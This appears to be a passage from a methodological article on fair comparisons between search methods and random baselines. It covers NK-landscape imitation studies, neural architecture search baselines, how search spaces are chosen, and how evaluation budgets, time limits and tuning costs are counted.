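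Reia and colleagues also compare their results on smooth landscapes with a single greedy hill climber. A random string has the wrong value in half its N bits on average, and each uphill move corrects one of them, so the climber needs N/2 moves on average. Dividing this by the baseline's 2^N updates gives their figure of N/2^(N+1). For 12 bits, the climber needs six updates and the baseline needs 4,096. They call this about 750 times lower, but the ratio is closer to 680.

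But this figure counts only the moves the climber makes, and it must also evaluate flips that don't raise the score. If it scores all 12 neighbours before each move, it needs about 73 evaluations. If it flips one random bit at a time and undoes the flip when the score falls, it needs about 30. The most efficient version tests each bit once and keeps the better value, which takes at most 13 evaluations. This always finds the optimum at K = 0 because no bit's best value depends on the others.

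| Method on a smooth 12-bit landscape | Evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Blind draws with repeats | 4,096 |
| Blind draws without repeats | 2,049 |
| Genetic algorithms at their best settings | about 2,050 |
| Imitation, Reia and colleagues' rule | about 205 |
| Imitation, Fontanari's rule | about 92 |
| Climber that scores all neighbours before each move | about 73 |
| Climber that tests random flips | about 30 |
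| Climber that tests each bit once | at most 13 |

With proper counting, the climber still wins on a smooth landscape, but the version that scores every neighbour beats Fontanari's imitators by only about a fifth. The advantage also depends on the landscape having a single maximum. On a rugged landscape the climber needs restarts, which Reia and colleagues did not test.

Reia and colleagues also tested a landscape without local maxima, the one-dimensional Ising model of a magnet, whose score rises with the number of neighbouring bits that agree. It has two best strings, all zeros and all ones, and large flat areas. The climber, which could make moves that left the score unchanged, took about 0.41 × N² moves, while the time that imitation and the genetic algorithms needed seemed to grow exponentially with N. They suspect that imitation did badly because the leading string kept switching between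 one near all zeros and one near all ones.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Fontanari concluded that cooperative groups with the right settings substantially outperform independent searchers. The title of the 2019 study calls the effectiveness of cooperative algorithms "surprisingly little". Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their set-ups.

Under Fontanari's rule, a searcher identical to the model always tests one of the model's neighbours. Under the 2019 rule, it flips exactly one bit at most 38% of the time, whatever the value of u, and otherwise flips none or more than one. If only 38% of such a searcher's updates were useful, a fiftyfold saving would shrink to about nineteenfold, close to the twentyfold saving that Reia and colleagues found. The match may be partly luck, since searchers away from the model's position also behave differently under the two rules.

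The studies also cover different degrees of ruggedness. Fontanari stopped at K = 4 and tuned p for each group size, while the 2019 study's most negative result is at K = 9 with a fixed u. The later finding that a group of 50 should not copy at all at K = 11 fits both studies. Reia and colleagues also averaged over 100 landscapes, and a few on which groups get stuck can greatly raise the average amount of computation.

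Reia and colleagues describe their K = 9 landscapes as "mildly rugged", which makes the defeat of imitation and evolution look more damaging than it is. The correlation between neighbours is 1/6, and by Buzas and Dinitz's formula such a landscape has about 207 maxima, two thirds as many as a completely random one. Ochoa and colleagues' 18-bit landscapes with K = 14 have the same correlation and average about 8,100 maxima, or 59% of the 13,801 at K = 17, where the landscape is completely random. By both correlation and number of maxima, K = 9 is much closer to random than to smooth, so "very rugged" would be a better label. The result shows that imitation and evolution at an ordinary mutation rate fail where scores give almost no usable information, as the no-free-lunch theorem would lead one to expect.

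The number of maxima does not determine how hard a landscape is to search, however. Buzas and Dinitz mention the "needle in a haystack", where every string has the same low score except one. This landscape has a single peak, but a search can find it only by guessing.

### Longer strings

Imitation's lead over blind search grows with the length of the string. Each extra bit doubles the time blind search needs, while on smooth landscapes the time imitation needs grows only about as fast as N ln N. Reia and colleagues fitted a curve to runs with 100 searchers. At 12 bits it gives about 17 rounds, or 1,700 updates, and blind search needs about 2.4 times as many. At 21 bits it gives 47 rounds, or 4,700 updates, and blind search needs 2.1 million, about 450 times as many. The genetic algorithms are also much faster than blind search on long strings, although Reia and colleagues suspect that their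 time still grows exponentially.

Something similar happens on rugged landscapes if K grows in proportion to N, so that the correlation between neighbours stays the same. With a correlation of 2/3, one string in 151 is a maximum at N = 12 and K = 3, and one in 682 at N = 21 and K = 6. The number of maxima rises from 27 to 3,075, but the number of strings rises much faster. A longer string has more neighbours, so it is less likely to score higher than all of them, and there are more routes to the best string that avoid the local maxima. Campos and Fontanari add that the local maxima of very long strings score only slightly above the landscape's average, which makes them easy to leave.

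Having more neighbours to move to doesn't help a search by itself. At K = N − 1, the share of strings that are local maxima also falls as N grows, but no search gains anything over blind search, because an uphill step gives no information about the strings beyond it. The lead over blind search grows only where neighbours' scores are correlated.

Strings of 30 bits or more have too many configurations for any of these methods to find the best one reliably, so studies of longer strings compare the best scores reached within a budget. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulated 100 firms that improve strings of 32 to 96 bits by changing one bit at a time and copy others when they get stuck. Some copied part of a successful neighbour's string without checking whether it suited their own. Others considered five combinations of bits that were common among the top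 firms, and adopted the best one only if it did not lower their score. At the highest values of K, checking raised the best score found by 0.022 to 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying often lowers a searcher's score under Fontanari's rule, which has no such check, so adding one looks like an obvious improvement.

The study does not show that checked imitation beats blind search, because its "blind" imitators copy without checking and no group samples at random. Its budget counts moves, so in the main version scoring candidates uses none of it, even when the greedy climber scores every neighbour before changing one bit. Almirall and Tucci report that adding a plausible penalty for checking candidates leaves the result unchanged. But at the highest K the scores are almost independent, so by the no-free-lunch argument nearly all of the gain there must come from scoring more distinct strings,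 through either uncounted evaluations or fewer repeats.

### Loosening the leader's hold

Since copies of the leader cause the trapping, limiting who can see the leader should help. Fontanari and Rodrigues (2015), in *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*, placed searchers on a ring where each could copy only from its nearest neighbours. On a 12-bit landscape with K = 4 and p = 0.5, imitation could do far worse than independent search in groups of 20 to 2,000 with more than 15 links per searcher. Cutting the links greatly improved such groups. With fewer links, copies of a good local maximum take many steps to spread round the ring, and meanwhile distant searchers explore elsewhere and may find something better.

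Groups of fewer than ten did best when every member could see all the others. Such groups produce few copies, so slower communication only delays the spread of good solutions. A small, fully connected group needed the least computation overall. Having fewer links helps a group that is too large, but choosing the right size matters more.

*Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) compared networks of different shapes but the same average number of links on a landscape with N = 16 and K = 5. The shape made little difference when the probability of copying, p, was below about 0.55. Above that, the differences were extreme, and random networks did better than scale-free ones, in which a few members have very many links.

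Letting the searchers move is another remedy. In *Mobility helps problem-solving systems to avoid Groupthink*, Gomes, Reia and colleagues (2018) scattered searchers over a square where each could copy only from those within a certain distance, again with N = 12, K = 4 and p = 0.5. When the searchers stood still and the radius covered about 12 others, groups of 53 performed worst. At that size, the strings initially differed in six of their 12 bits on average, and in a sample run this fell to about three as the group gathered around local maxima. When each searcher took a long random step before every update, the strings stayed diverse and imitation beat independent search at every group size, although the average number of others within reach did not change. Moving helps because it separates the leader from its copies, so they cannot draw it back when it explores.

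Movement can also slow the search, as it did slightly on smooth landscapes. With a radius that covered only about three other agents, agents that stood still avoided trapping, and movement slowed the search because it spread local maxima to parts of the square they would not otherwise have reached. With a radius four times as large, which covered about 50 others, movement only delayed trapping.

Gomes and colleagues say they are studying group behaviour, not proposing a new optimisation method, and that they don't expect imitation to be much faster than independent search on rugged landscapes. Each remedy also adds a setting, such as the number of links, the radius or the step length, and the best value depends on the landscape's ruggedness and the group's size.

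## Choosing the search space and the baselines

Every searcher on an NK landscape works on the same strings of N bits, but on a real AI task researchers must decide which configurations each method may try and how likely each one is to be sampled. This decision can change the outcome more than the search method does. A fair comparison first requires the baseline to sample the same space as the method under test, under the same limits and with the same starting knowledge.

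### The same space, limits and head start

An evolutionary search's starting point can give it an advantage over random search that is easy to overlook. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects published results for einspace, a very broad space of neural networks, on seven classification tasks. Random search tried 1,000 networks per task. An evolutionary search that started from ResNet-18, a standard image network, tried only 500 and had lower error on six of the seven tasks. But ResNet-18 alone, without any search, also beat random search on those six. When evolution started from scratch, with 1,000 evaluations, it beat random search on only three tasks.

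Evolution improved on ResNet-18 in all seven tasks, so it may have contributed something. A fair blind control would make the same kinds of random changes to ResNet-18 that evolution makes and keep the best of 500. Nobody can tell from the published figures how well this control would have done.

Limits on size matter for a similar reason. *Universal Neural Architecture Space* (2025) cites a critique that found the number of parameters to be the best predictor of a network's accuracy in NAS-Bench, a family of benchmarks for architecture search. If only one side may build large networks, the comparison may mostly measure size. Jeong and colleagues' system, AgentNAS, had an error of 15.5% on the image benchmark CIFAR-100 with 26 million parameters, against 24.0% for the rival GAEA DARTS with 4.9 million. When they capped AgentNAS at its rival's size, its error rose to 18.1%, so about 2.6 points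 of its 8.5-point lead came with the extra size. The cap lowered its error on two other tasks.

Methods that use a language model also get a head start from what the model knows about the task. Jeong and colleagues ran AgentNAS on four tasks with and without telling its language model what the task was. Telling it cut the error from 2.4% to 0.9% on adding three handwritten digits and from 3.5% to 1.0% on multiplying them. It made almost no difference on identifying authors, and on predicting the results of chess games the error rose from 31.4% to 35.3%. These are single runs, but the first two gaps are large. Gideoni and colleagues also found that the prompt affects results, and they give every method the same one. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) similarly gives three evolutionary methods the same archive of expert designs, filter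 for candidates and procedure for choosing which ones to train.

### Three kinds of blind draw

Blind samplers differ in how much prior knowledge they use. A uniform sampler gives every configuration the same probability. A second kind draws from ranges that an expert chose because they had worked before. A third repeatedly sends a language model the same prompt, so each independent draw reflects the task knowledge encoded in the model.

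Even "uniform" sampling can mean several things. Suppose a network has 20 optional layers. A sampler that tosses a coin for each layer makes every combination equally likely, and 96% of its networks have between 6 and 14 layers. A sampler that first picks the number of layers, with equal probability from 0 to 20, falls in that range only 43% of the time. If the best networks have four layers, the second sampler is a much stronger baseline. *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling* (2026) similarly reports that most random draws from a real architecture space fall within one range of complexity.

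The way a learning rate is sampled can change a baseline's score by several points. Suppose the score is 70 at a learning rate of 0.001 and falls by 10 points for every factor of ten away from it, and the sampler covers the range from 0.00001 to 0.1. The best of ten log-uniform draws averages 68.2. The best of ten uniform draws averages only 62.0, because 90% of uniform draws are above 0.01, more than ten times the best value. A method that scores 66 would beat the uniform baseline by four points but lose to the log-uniform baseline by about two, although both baselines are blind and use ten evaluations.

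Log-uniform sampling is usually better for learning rates. The final rates in AgentNAS ranged from 0.000075 to 0.2 across 17 tasks, and 13 of the 17 were below 0.01. A fair baseline, though, samples from the same distribution as the method's first population, whether or not that distribution is log-uniform.

An expert's search range may reflect the results of an earlier search. In its last stage, AgentNAS lets the learning rate vary between a quarter and four times a value that the language model chose after up to 160 scored trials. A random draw from that range ignores the scores of the current search, but it benefits from the earlier trials, so the baseline's budget should include them.

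Draws from a language model can be a very strong or a very weak baseline. On a task of identifying a word's language, the first working network that the model in AgentNAS proposed had an error of 0.32% after full training, lower than the 0.85% of the network selected after 160 evaluations. On the other five tasks where Jeong and colleagues made this comparison, the first network was much worse than the selected one, with an error of 70% against 11% in the most extreme case. When the method under test uses a language model to write its candidates, independent draws from the same model are the matching baseline. Uniformly random program text would almost never run, so beating it would not show that the method's search helps.

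### A ladder of baselines

Beating blind sampling does not show which part of a method helped, so each intermediate baseline adds back one more part. The table continues the running example with invented scores, and every row after the first uses 50 evaluations.

| Baseline | What it adds to the row above | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | | 58.0 |
| Best of 50 random draws | Repeated tries | 65.0 |
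| Independent hill climbers with restarts | Building on good candidates | 65.6 |
| Population without copying | Dropping weak searchers | 65.8 |
| Full method | Imitation or recombination | 66.0 |

Each hill climber restarts from a new random configuration when it gets stuck, without using the other climbers' results. In the population without copying, the searchers run in parallel, and new random starts periodically replace the weakest ones. In the full method, the weakest searchers copy from the strongest or recombine their features. Only the comparison between the fourth and fifth rows tests imitation or recombination, and it shows a gain of 0.2 points. Comparing the second row directly with the last would attribute a full point to copying.

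A simple hill climber can outperform a genetic algorithm even on a problem that should suit the genetic algorithm. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1993) discusses a "Royal Road" function that scores a 64-bit string by how many of its eight 8-bit blocks consist entirely of ones. This should have suited a genetic algorithm, because recombination can join blocks that different strings have completed. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations to find the best string, while a climber that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, needed about 6,200. Blind sampling would need about 2^64 draws, so a comparison with blind sampling alone would have made the genetic algorithm look very good.

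Part of the trouble was "hitchhiking". When a string with a completed block spreads through the population, its useless bits spread with it and crowd out blocks that other strings have completed. Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised genetic algorithm, which draws random strings, saves every completed block and combines the saved blocks at once. A random string completes any given block with probability 1/256, so collecting all eight takes about 700 draws on average. Recombination can therefore speed up search a great deal, but the real algorithm did not achieve this speedup.

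Recombination also changes many features at once, and large changes can help by themselves. Jones (1995), in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-Based Search*, proposed a test of whether recombination gains more than large mutations would without a population. A well-known control of this kind, "headless chicken" crossover, recombines each selected parent with a newly generated random string instead of another member of the population. The change is as large as before, but the random string carries no information from the search. If the results stay the same, the gain did not come from the population's good features.

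Under the same control, Fontanari's imitators become blind random walkers, because copying one differing bit from a random string is the same as flipping a random bit. Without copying, his rule uses no feedback, so the middle rows of the ladder do not apply. His comparison with independent search therefore tested copying directly, but it could not show whether copying makes better use of the scores than hill climbing does.

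### Architecture search as a test case

The best-documented example of weak baselines comes from neural architecture search. The original papers compared ENAS with a random search that tried only one network, and DARTS with random searches that tried only 8 or 24, depending on the task. When Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing power as DARTS, it tried more than 300 networks on a text-prediction task and more than 700 on an image task. It could try this many because it stopped weak candidates early, which also makes it a slightly stronger baseline than pure blind search.

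On the text task, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The published figure for ENAS was 56.3, but the DARTS team measured 58.6 when they retrained the ENAS design with their own code, so random search either tied with ENAS or beat it, depending on which figure is right. On the image task, the best of ten random-search training runs beat ENAS with an error of 2.85%, but the average was 3.03%. DARTS averaged 2.76%, and the random baseline in the DARTS paper averaged 3.29%. Giving random search enough compute therefore removed about half of DARTS's apparent lead.

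Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight methods on five image data sets. The methods had different search spaces and training procedures, which made their published accuracies impossible to compare. For each method, Yang and colleagues therefore drew eight random networks from its own space, ran the method eight times, and trained all 16 networks in the same way. They reported the relative improvement

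RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the networks the method found and Acc_r is that of the random ones. An advantage from the space or the training raises both numbers, so it largely cancels out.

Of the 40 results, 13 were negative, meaning the method did worse than an average random network. Only PDARTS had positive results on all five data sets. The results ranged from −3.44% to 2.87%, and only seven exceeded 1%. Seven of the eight methods had a positive result on CIFAR-10, the data set their developers had tuned them on.

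These results are worse for the methods than they look, because the baseline is an average random network, not the best of several. Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, and their accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The relative improvement of DARTS on this data set was 0.32%, or about 0.31 points, which is 1.35 standard deviations. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of seven random networks would do as well on average.

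The 214 networks ranged in accuracy from 96.18% to 97.56%. The paper describes this as a range of one percentage point, but the full range was 1.4 points, and it was the distance from the average that stayed within one point. Such differences look small when accuracy is close to 100%. The best network was only 0.55% more accurate than the average network in relative terms, but it made 18% fewer errors. Part of the spread was luck, since training the same network with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average.

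In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the training procedure affected accuracy far more than the choice of network. Eight random networks from the DARTS space gained more than three percentage points when trained with the most elaborate procedure instead of the plainest, whereas the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the elaborate procedure, the best of the eight reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. Replacing the space's operations with a deliberately poor set lowered average accuracy by 0.18 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy came mostly from the training and the networks' overall layout, both designed by people.

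### What has changed since

One response has been to build wider search spaces. *FX-DARTS* (2025) acknowledges that random search is competitive in the DARTS space and that accuracies there vary little. It loosens the rules on how the parts of a network connect. *Universal Neural Architecture Space* covers convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two. It reports better networks than those from older spaces, which is evidence for the new space but not for any particular search method.

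Language models can now also design the space. In AgentNAS, a language model proposes networks and learns from their scores for up to 160 evaluations. It then turns its best design into a template with interchangeable parts, and a conventional algorithm searches the combinations. Random search with 160 evaluations in the resulting spaces had errors of 0.46%, 11.3% and 33.5% on three tasks, compared with 13.0%, 69.1% and 38.5% for random search with 1,000 evaluations in einspace. The comparison is not quite even, because AgentNAS's first stage had already used up to 160 evaluations and the training settings differed. Retraining AgentNAS's final networks with einspace's settings raised the error on the second task from 8.5% to 18.0%, so the settings explain only a small part of the 58-point gap between the random-search results.

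Within the AgentNAS spaces, random search and regularized evolution each won three of six tasks. Jeong and colleagues call them comparable, but evolution won by 2 to 5 points, while random search won by less than one point on two tasks and by a small margin on the third, which uses a different measure. Evolution also had a head start, because its first population included the language model's own design and small variations on it. Each result comes from a single run. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline ten times, results on the three tasks evolution won had standard deviations of about 3 to 4 points. Much of that variation may come from the design stage, which the two searches shared, so evolution may have a real advantage on these tasks, but one run of each search is not enough to establish it.

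Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026) conclude in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* that methods which optimise a network's design and its weights as two linked problems are generally more accurate and efficient than methods that sample designs. They compare results reported in separate studies, so differences in search space and training can affect the ranking. Yang and colleagues had found that training alone can make a difference of three points.

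### When a good space makes every method look alike

A developer whose method only ties with random search can rightly object that the search space was too good. If nearly every network in the space scores well, even an excellent method can do little better than random search. A tie means that the good results come from the space, but it does not show that search is useless in other spaces.

Jeong and colleagues' collection of published results includes two search spaces where this can be checked. PC-DARTS searches the DARTS space, and Bonsai-Net searches a different one. The table gives error rates as percentages.

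| Task | Random search, DARTS space | PC-DARTS | Random search, Bonsai space | Bonsai-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits | 2.9 | 3.4 | 65.8 | 2.1 |
| Multiplying digits | 3.5 | 3.3 | 60.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognising languages | 9.9 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| Counting kinds of object | 9.3 | 7.7 | 75.2 | 8.5 |
| Identifying authors | 52.3 | 50.9 | 71.0 | 51.4 |
| Locating satellite images | 4.5 | 5.4 | 36.4 | 4.3 |
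| Predicting chess results | 40.8 | 42.8 | 31.2 | 39.2 |

In the DARTS space, random search and PC-DARTS each win three tasks and tie on one. In the Bonsai space, the search method wins six of seven, mostly by very large margins. The budgets were not equal, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points. On the chess task, random search in the Bonsai space had the lowest error of all the methods in the collection, so even a space where random search usually fails can suit a particular task.

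Researchers can check whether a search space is too narrow before running a comparison. Yang and colleagues recommend sampling some random configurations and reporting the average and standard deviation of their performance. If the standard deviation is hardly larger than the variation from retraining the same network, no search method can show much advantage in that space, and testing one requires a wider space.

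A wide space tests a search method better, but it does not necessarily make a good network easier to get. On the object-counting task, random search in the DARTS space had an error of 9.3%, while evolution in einspace had 39.4%, even when it started from ResNet-18. According to *Neural Architecture Search*, a small space full of expert choices makes good networks easier to find, while a large one built from basic parts takes longer to search but may contain something new. The number of networks in a space does not show which kind it is. The DARTS space contains about 10^18 networks, but the 214 that Yang and colleagues sampled were nearly all equally good.

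## Matching the budgets

Two searches can each make 50 evaluations in the same search space and still use very different amounts of compute. One may spend hours choosing its candidates, train them for longer or rely on earlier tuning runs that nobody counted. A fair comparison needs to count all the compute each search uses, in the same unit.

### What each unit favours

Counting evaluations favours methods that use a lot of computation to choose each candidate, because that computation isn't counted. Model-based optimisers, for example, fit a statistical model to the scores so far and use it to pick the next candidate. *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (Ambrosini, 2026) tested one called RBFMOpt on an office design with 22 settings, using a fast emulator instead of the physical simulation. RBFMOpt made 500 evaluations in 2.7 minutes, and a faster method could make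 about 3,200 in the same time. Counting minutes instead of evaluations reversed RBFMOpt's ranking.

That reversal depends on evaluations being fast. One run of the original simulation takes about 7 minutes, so 500 runs would take 58 hours, and a few minutes of model fitting would make no difference. *Acquisition for Spherical-Linear Bayesian Optimization on the Cube* (2026) shows how to find the best method for any evaluation time from a single experiment. It records the time each method spends fitting its model and choosing candidates, then adds the chosen evaluation time. In Ambrosini's case, RBFMOpt takes about 0.32 seconds per evaluation and the faster method about 0.05. If every evaluation took one second longer, the faster method would make 1.26 times as many evaluations as RBFMOpt in the same time, instead of 6.4 times as many.

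Random search can finish sooner than guided search when many machines are available, because its draws do not have to wait for each other's scores. *Autotune* (2018) compares 250 random configurations with a hybrid search that evaluates 25 configurations in each of ten rounds. With 250 machines, random search finishes in about the time of one round, while the hybrid needs ten. With 25 machines, both take about ten rounds, and the hybrid can use the scores from earlier rounds to choose later configurations.

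Counting training steps favours methods that reuse data or partly trained networks. *Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Franke, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) tuned agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated world, and counted every step any agent took. Random search trained 20 configurations for a million steps each, or 20 million in total, so its learning curve has to be stretched by a factor of 20. If the best configuration reached a score after 500,000 of its own steps, the search took 10 million steps to reach it. The paper's evolutionary method, SEARL, took only 2 million steps in total because its 20 agents shared their experience.

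But each SEARL agent received a million training updates, as many as each agent in the random search. The tenfold saving disappears when the budget is counted in updates, although SEARL's networks started small, so its early updates took less compute. Environment steps are the right unit when they are hard to collect, as with a physical robot, but with a fast simulator most of the compute goes to the updates.

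Matching budgets by money matters most when a language model writes the candidates. A method that uses feedback has to put earlier candidates and their scores into its prompt, which makes each call longer. Suppose a fixed prompt has 2,000 tokens, a prompt with feedback has 10,000, and each reply has 2,000. At a single price per token, blind sampling can produce three candidates for the price of one written with feedback. The difference hardly matters if testing a candidate costs far more than writing it.

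### Time limits that only one side keeps

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, examined a misleading result from their own system, Orcetra, which searches for a good prediction model mainly by guided random sampling. With a limit of 60 seconds per data set, Orcetra won on 57.1% of 513 data sets, against 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, two established systems. But Orcetra checked the time limit only before starting each candidate model and never interrupted one that was running, so it took a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

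Zhang and Zhao then enforced the time limit externally, gave each system the same share of the processor and stopped Orcetra from choosing its winner on the test data. On the 143 data sets they ran again, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over each rival was no longer statistically significant. They attribute 4.8 points of the fall to the change in how Orcetra chose its winner and most of the rest to unequal computing time. That split is uncertain, because in an earlier test with a 30-second limit, Orcetra beat FLAML on 78.4% of data sets even though their median times matched.

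A busy machine can also change the result. When Zhang and Zhao repeated the 131 regression tasks under heavier load, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although its scores were identical on 117 tasks. FLAML and AutoGluon had kept roughly to their time limits and completed fewer trials, while Orcetra had run for longer. Methods compared by time therefore have to run under the same load.

*ADAPT for Science* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Warm-up, screening, short test runs and scheduling all use up the same time limit, and a result that arrives after the deadline does not count.

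### Evaluations that nobody counts

In the running example, a method reached 66% with 50 evaluations, and the best of 50 random variants averaged 65%. Suppose the method's count left out 20 evaluations for the initial population and 30 for choosing the mutation rate. The method would then have used 100 evaluations. The best of 100 random variants averages 65.8%, so the method's lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.2 points.

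An initial population can take up much of a small budget. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Which?*, compared eight optimisers on 22 software systems and gave their genetic algorithm a population of 50. After 100 evaluations, half its candidates came from the initial population, which was chosen before selection began. This may be one reason it initially trailed the model-based methods, which used only 30 initial samples.

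Failed candidates also use part of the budget, though often less than successful ones. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026), language models rewrote programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes. About 30% of the new programs failed a two-second screening, while the next stage took 30 to 60 seconds. Counting only the survivors would leave out about 43 failures for every 100 survivors, and counting each failure as a full evaluation would overstate the computing time it used. Measuring the budget by the time or money each candidate used avoids both errors. Whole runs can fail too, and about $90 of the roughly $400 spent on language models went on exploratory and failed runs.

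Both searches should handle repeated configurations the same way. A cache stores every score and returns it when the same configuration comes up again, so repeats take almost no compute. If both searches share a cache, neither uses up its budget on repeats. If only the evolutionary search has one, part of its lead comes from not re-evaluating repeats. Jiang and colleagues count only distinct configurations, which has the same effect as a shared cache.

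Versions of the same algorithm can treat repeated configurations differently. Ambrosini compared four versions of NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm. One removes duplicates, one counts them towards the budget, and the documentation of the other two doesn't specify what they do. Caching is less suitable when scores are noisy, because measuring the same configuration again gives new information.

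Some omissions work against the population-based method. Blind search is scored on the best of everything it has tried, but a population may lose good candidates. Ambrosini found that reporting only the final population, instead of everything evaluated, understated some results by up to a third.

### What tuning costs

In a hypothetical case, imitative search has a rescaled cost C of 0.5 at its best copying rate, half that of blind search with repeats. But researchers found that rate by running one search at each of ten copying rates. No rate did better than 0.5, so the ten trials had a total C of at least 5. The final search at the chosen rate raises the total to at least 5.5, or to 10 if the other nine rates averaged 1, compared with 1 for blind search.

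Tuning is pointless on a single landscape, because the first trial that finds the best string has already solved the problem. It can help only if the chosen rate also works on other landscapes. On each further landscape, the tuned search has a C 0.5 lower than blind search, so it makes up for the tuning trials after 10 landscapes if their total C is 5, and after 19 if it is 9.5. It never makes up for them compared with blind search without repeats, whose C is also about 0.5. Reliable tuning would take even more search, since one search per rate is too few to identify the best rate.

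A comparison can avoid tuning by running every method with its published default settings, as *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2026) did with 20 optimisers. However, defaults reflect someone else's earlier tuning, and they differ between versions of the same algorithm. Across Ambrosini's four versions of NSGA-II, the default chance of mutating a setting varied by a factor of 4.5. The four versions' results differed by up to 5%, more than the results of three different algorithms from standard software libraries did.

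Ambrosini's software, SilverHawk, was one of the tools compared, and its settings came from work on an earlier building problem of the same kind. The study discloses this and includes, for reference, the library algorithms, which Ambrosini had not configured. That is a sensible precaution when nobody can reconstruct how much effort past tuning took.

### Cheap evaluations for both sides

Many architecture searches train each candidate only briefly and judge it by an early score. If the random-search baseline has to train every network fully, it can test far fewer candidates in the same computing time, although short training is unrelated to how a method chooses candidates.

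Early stopping gives random search the same saving. In Li and Talwalkar's version, every random network trains for one epoch, a single pass through the data. The best quarter continue until they have had four times as much training, then the best quarter of those, and so on. Starting with 256 networks, 64 reach 4 epochs, 16 reach 16, 4 reach 64 and one reaches 256. If each network resumes where it stopped, the total is 1,024 epochs, as much as four full trainings. Training all 256 fully would take 65,536 epochs. Scores affect how long each network trains but not which networks are drawn.

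Early scores can mislead, however. Li and Talwalkar compared four finalists on a text-prediction task after 300 epochs and again after 3,600. The network found by DARTS was last at 300 epochs but finished second, while one that had tied for second finished last. The early scores ranged only from 63.8 to 64.0, so the reshuffling isn't surprising. But rankings can change after any cut-off, and a method that trains its candidates for longer before judging them has an advantage that does not come from its choice of candidates.

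Weight sharing takes even less compute. The search trains one large set of weights that all candidate networks share, then uses them to score each candidate. Li and Talwalkar scored 2,000 random networks this way in each of four trials and trained the best one from each trial from scratch. Their final network reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with a published 55.7 for DARTS (lower is better). Their search took 1.25 days on one graphics processor, and the DARTS search took 2 days. A repeat with new random seeds reached only 56.5, so the small lead may be luck.

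The 1.25 days also exclude tuning, since Li and Talwalkar tried four versions of their method, with four trials each, and counted only the last version. Retraining the winning networks takes about a day per version, so the total time was probably over four days. They report that the tuning behind DARTS is undocumented, so an exact comparison is impossible.

### A full example: searching for quantum codes

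A quantum error-correcting code stores a few protected qubits, the units of quantum information, in a larger number of physical qubits. Cruz-Benito and colleagues compared several searches for such codes on eight layouts. They scored each search by adding up the largest number of protected qubits it found for each layout. A computer can calculate this score exactly, so it has no measurement noise.

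| Search | Listed evaluations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,000 | 172 |
| Random | 80,000 | 299 |
| Hand-written starting program | 21,962 | 276 |
| Genetic algorithm on formulas | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language model, second campaign | 15,690 | 464 |
| Language model, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |

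The paper describes random search's score of 299 as an equal-budget result, but its 80,000 evaluations match only the budget of the genetic algorithm on formulas. Raising random search's budget tenfold, from 8,000 evaluations to 80,000, increased its score by a factor of only 1.7, to 299. Random search had nearly six times as many evaluations as the genetic algorithm on programs and still scored less than a third as much.

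The first language-model campaign had 2.7 times as many listed evaluations as random search. If random search's score kept rising by a factor of 1.7 with each tenfold increase in evaluations, random search would reach about 380 with the campaign's budget and would need roughly three million evaluations to reach 704. Structured search clearly beats random search on this score.

The clearest evidence that feedback helps is the comparison at 80,000 evaluations. Random search and the genetic algorithm both worked directly on the short formulas that define a code. Over five runs each, the genetic algorithm averaged a score of 703 and random search averaged 299. The language-model results are harder to interpret because the language-model campaigns began from a hand-written program that scored 276 without any search, and the study has no control in which the language model writes programs without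 seeing scores.

The evaluation counts for the language-model campaigns may also be too low. The paper describes these entries as the best program from each campaign, and the starting program alone accounts for 21,962 evaluations. This suggests that the counts cover only the codes generated by the final program, not the programs tried along the way. The third campaign lists a quarter as many evaluations as the first for the same score, but it cost $50 and took 21 hours, compared with $15 and 5 hours for the first.

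A code with a high score here is not necessarily useful. A code's distance is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the stored information without detection, and it must be at least 3 for the code to correct even one error. The genetic algorithm on programs found only codes with a distance of at most 2. The language-model search found codes with a distance of 12, although its highest-scoring ones had at most 4. Cruz-Benito and colleagues point out that the genetic algorithm received no feedback on distance, so its failure to find high-distance codes is weak evidence of what it could do.

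### Plotting the whole curve

A comparison at a single budget can mislead even if the budgets match exactly. Jiang and colleagues counted an optimiser among the best on a system if no other was statistically better. Random search was among the best on 8 of the 22 systems after 500 evaluations, and on 18 after 3,000. Part of this improvement comes from the small size of some search spaces. Four of the systems have fewer than 900 configurations each, so 3,000 distinct evaluations would cover them completely. The same number would cover between 44% and 73% of the configurations on five others.

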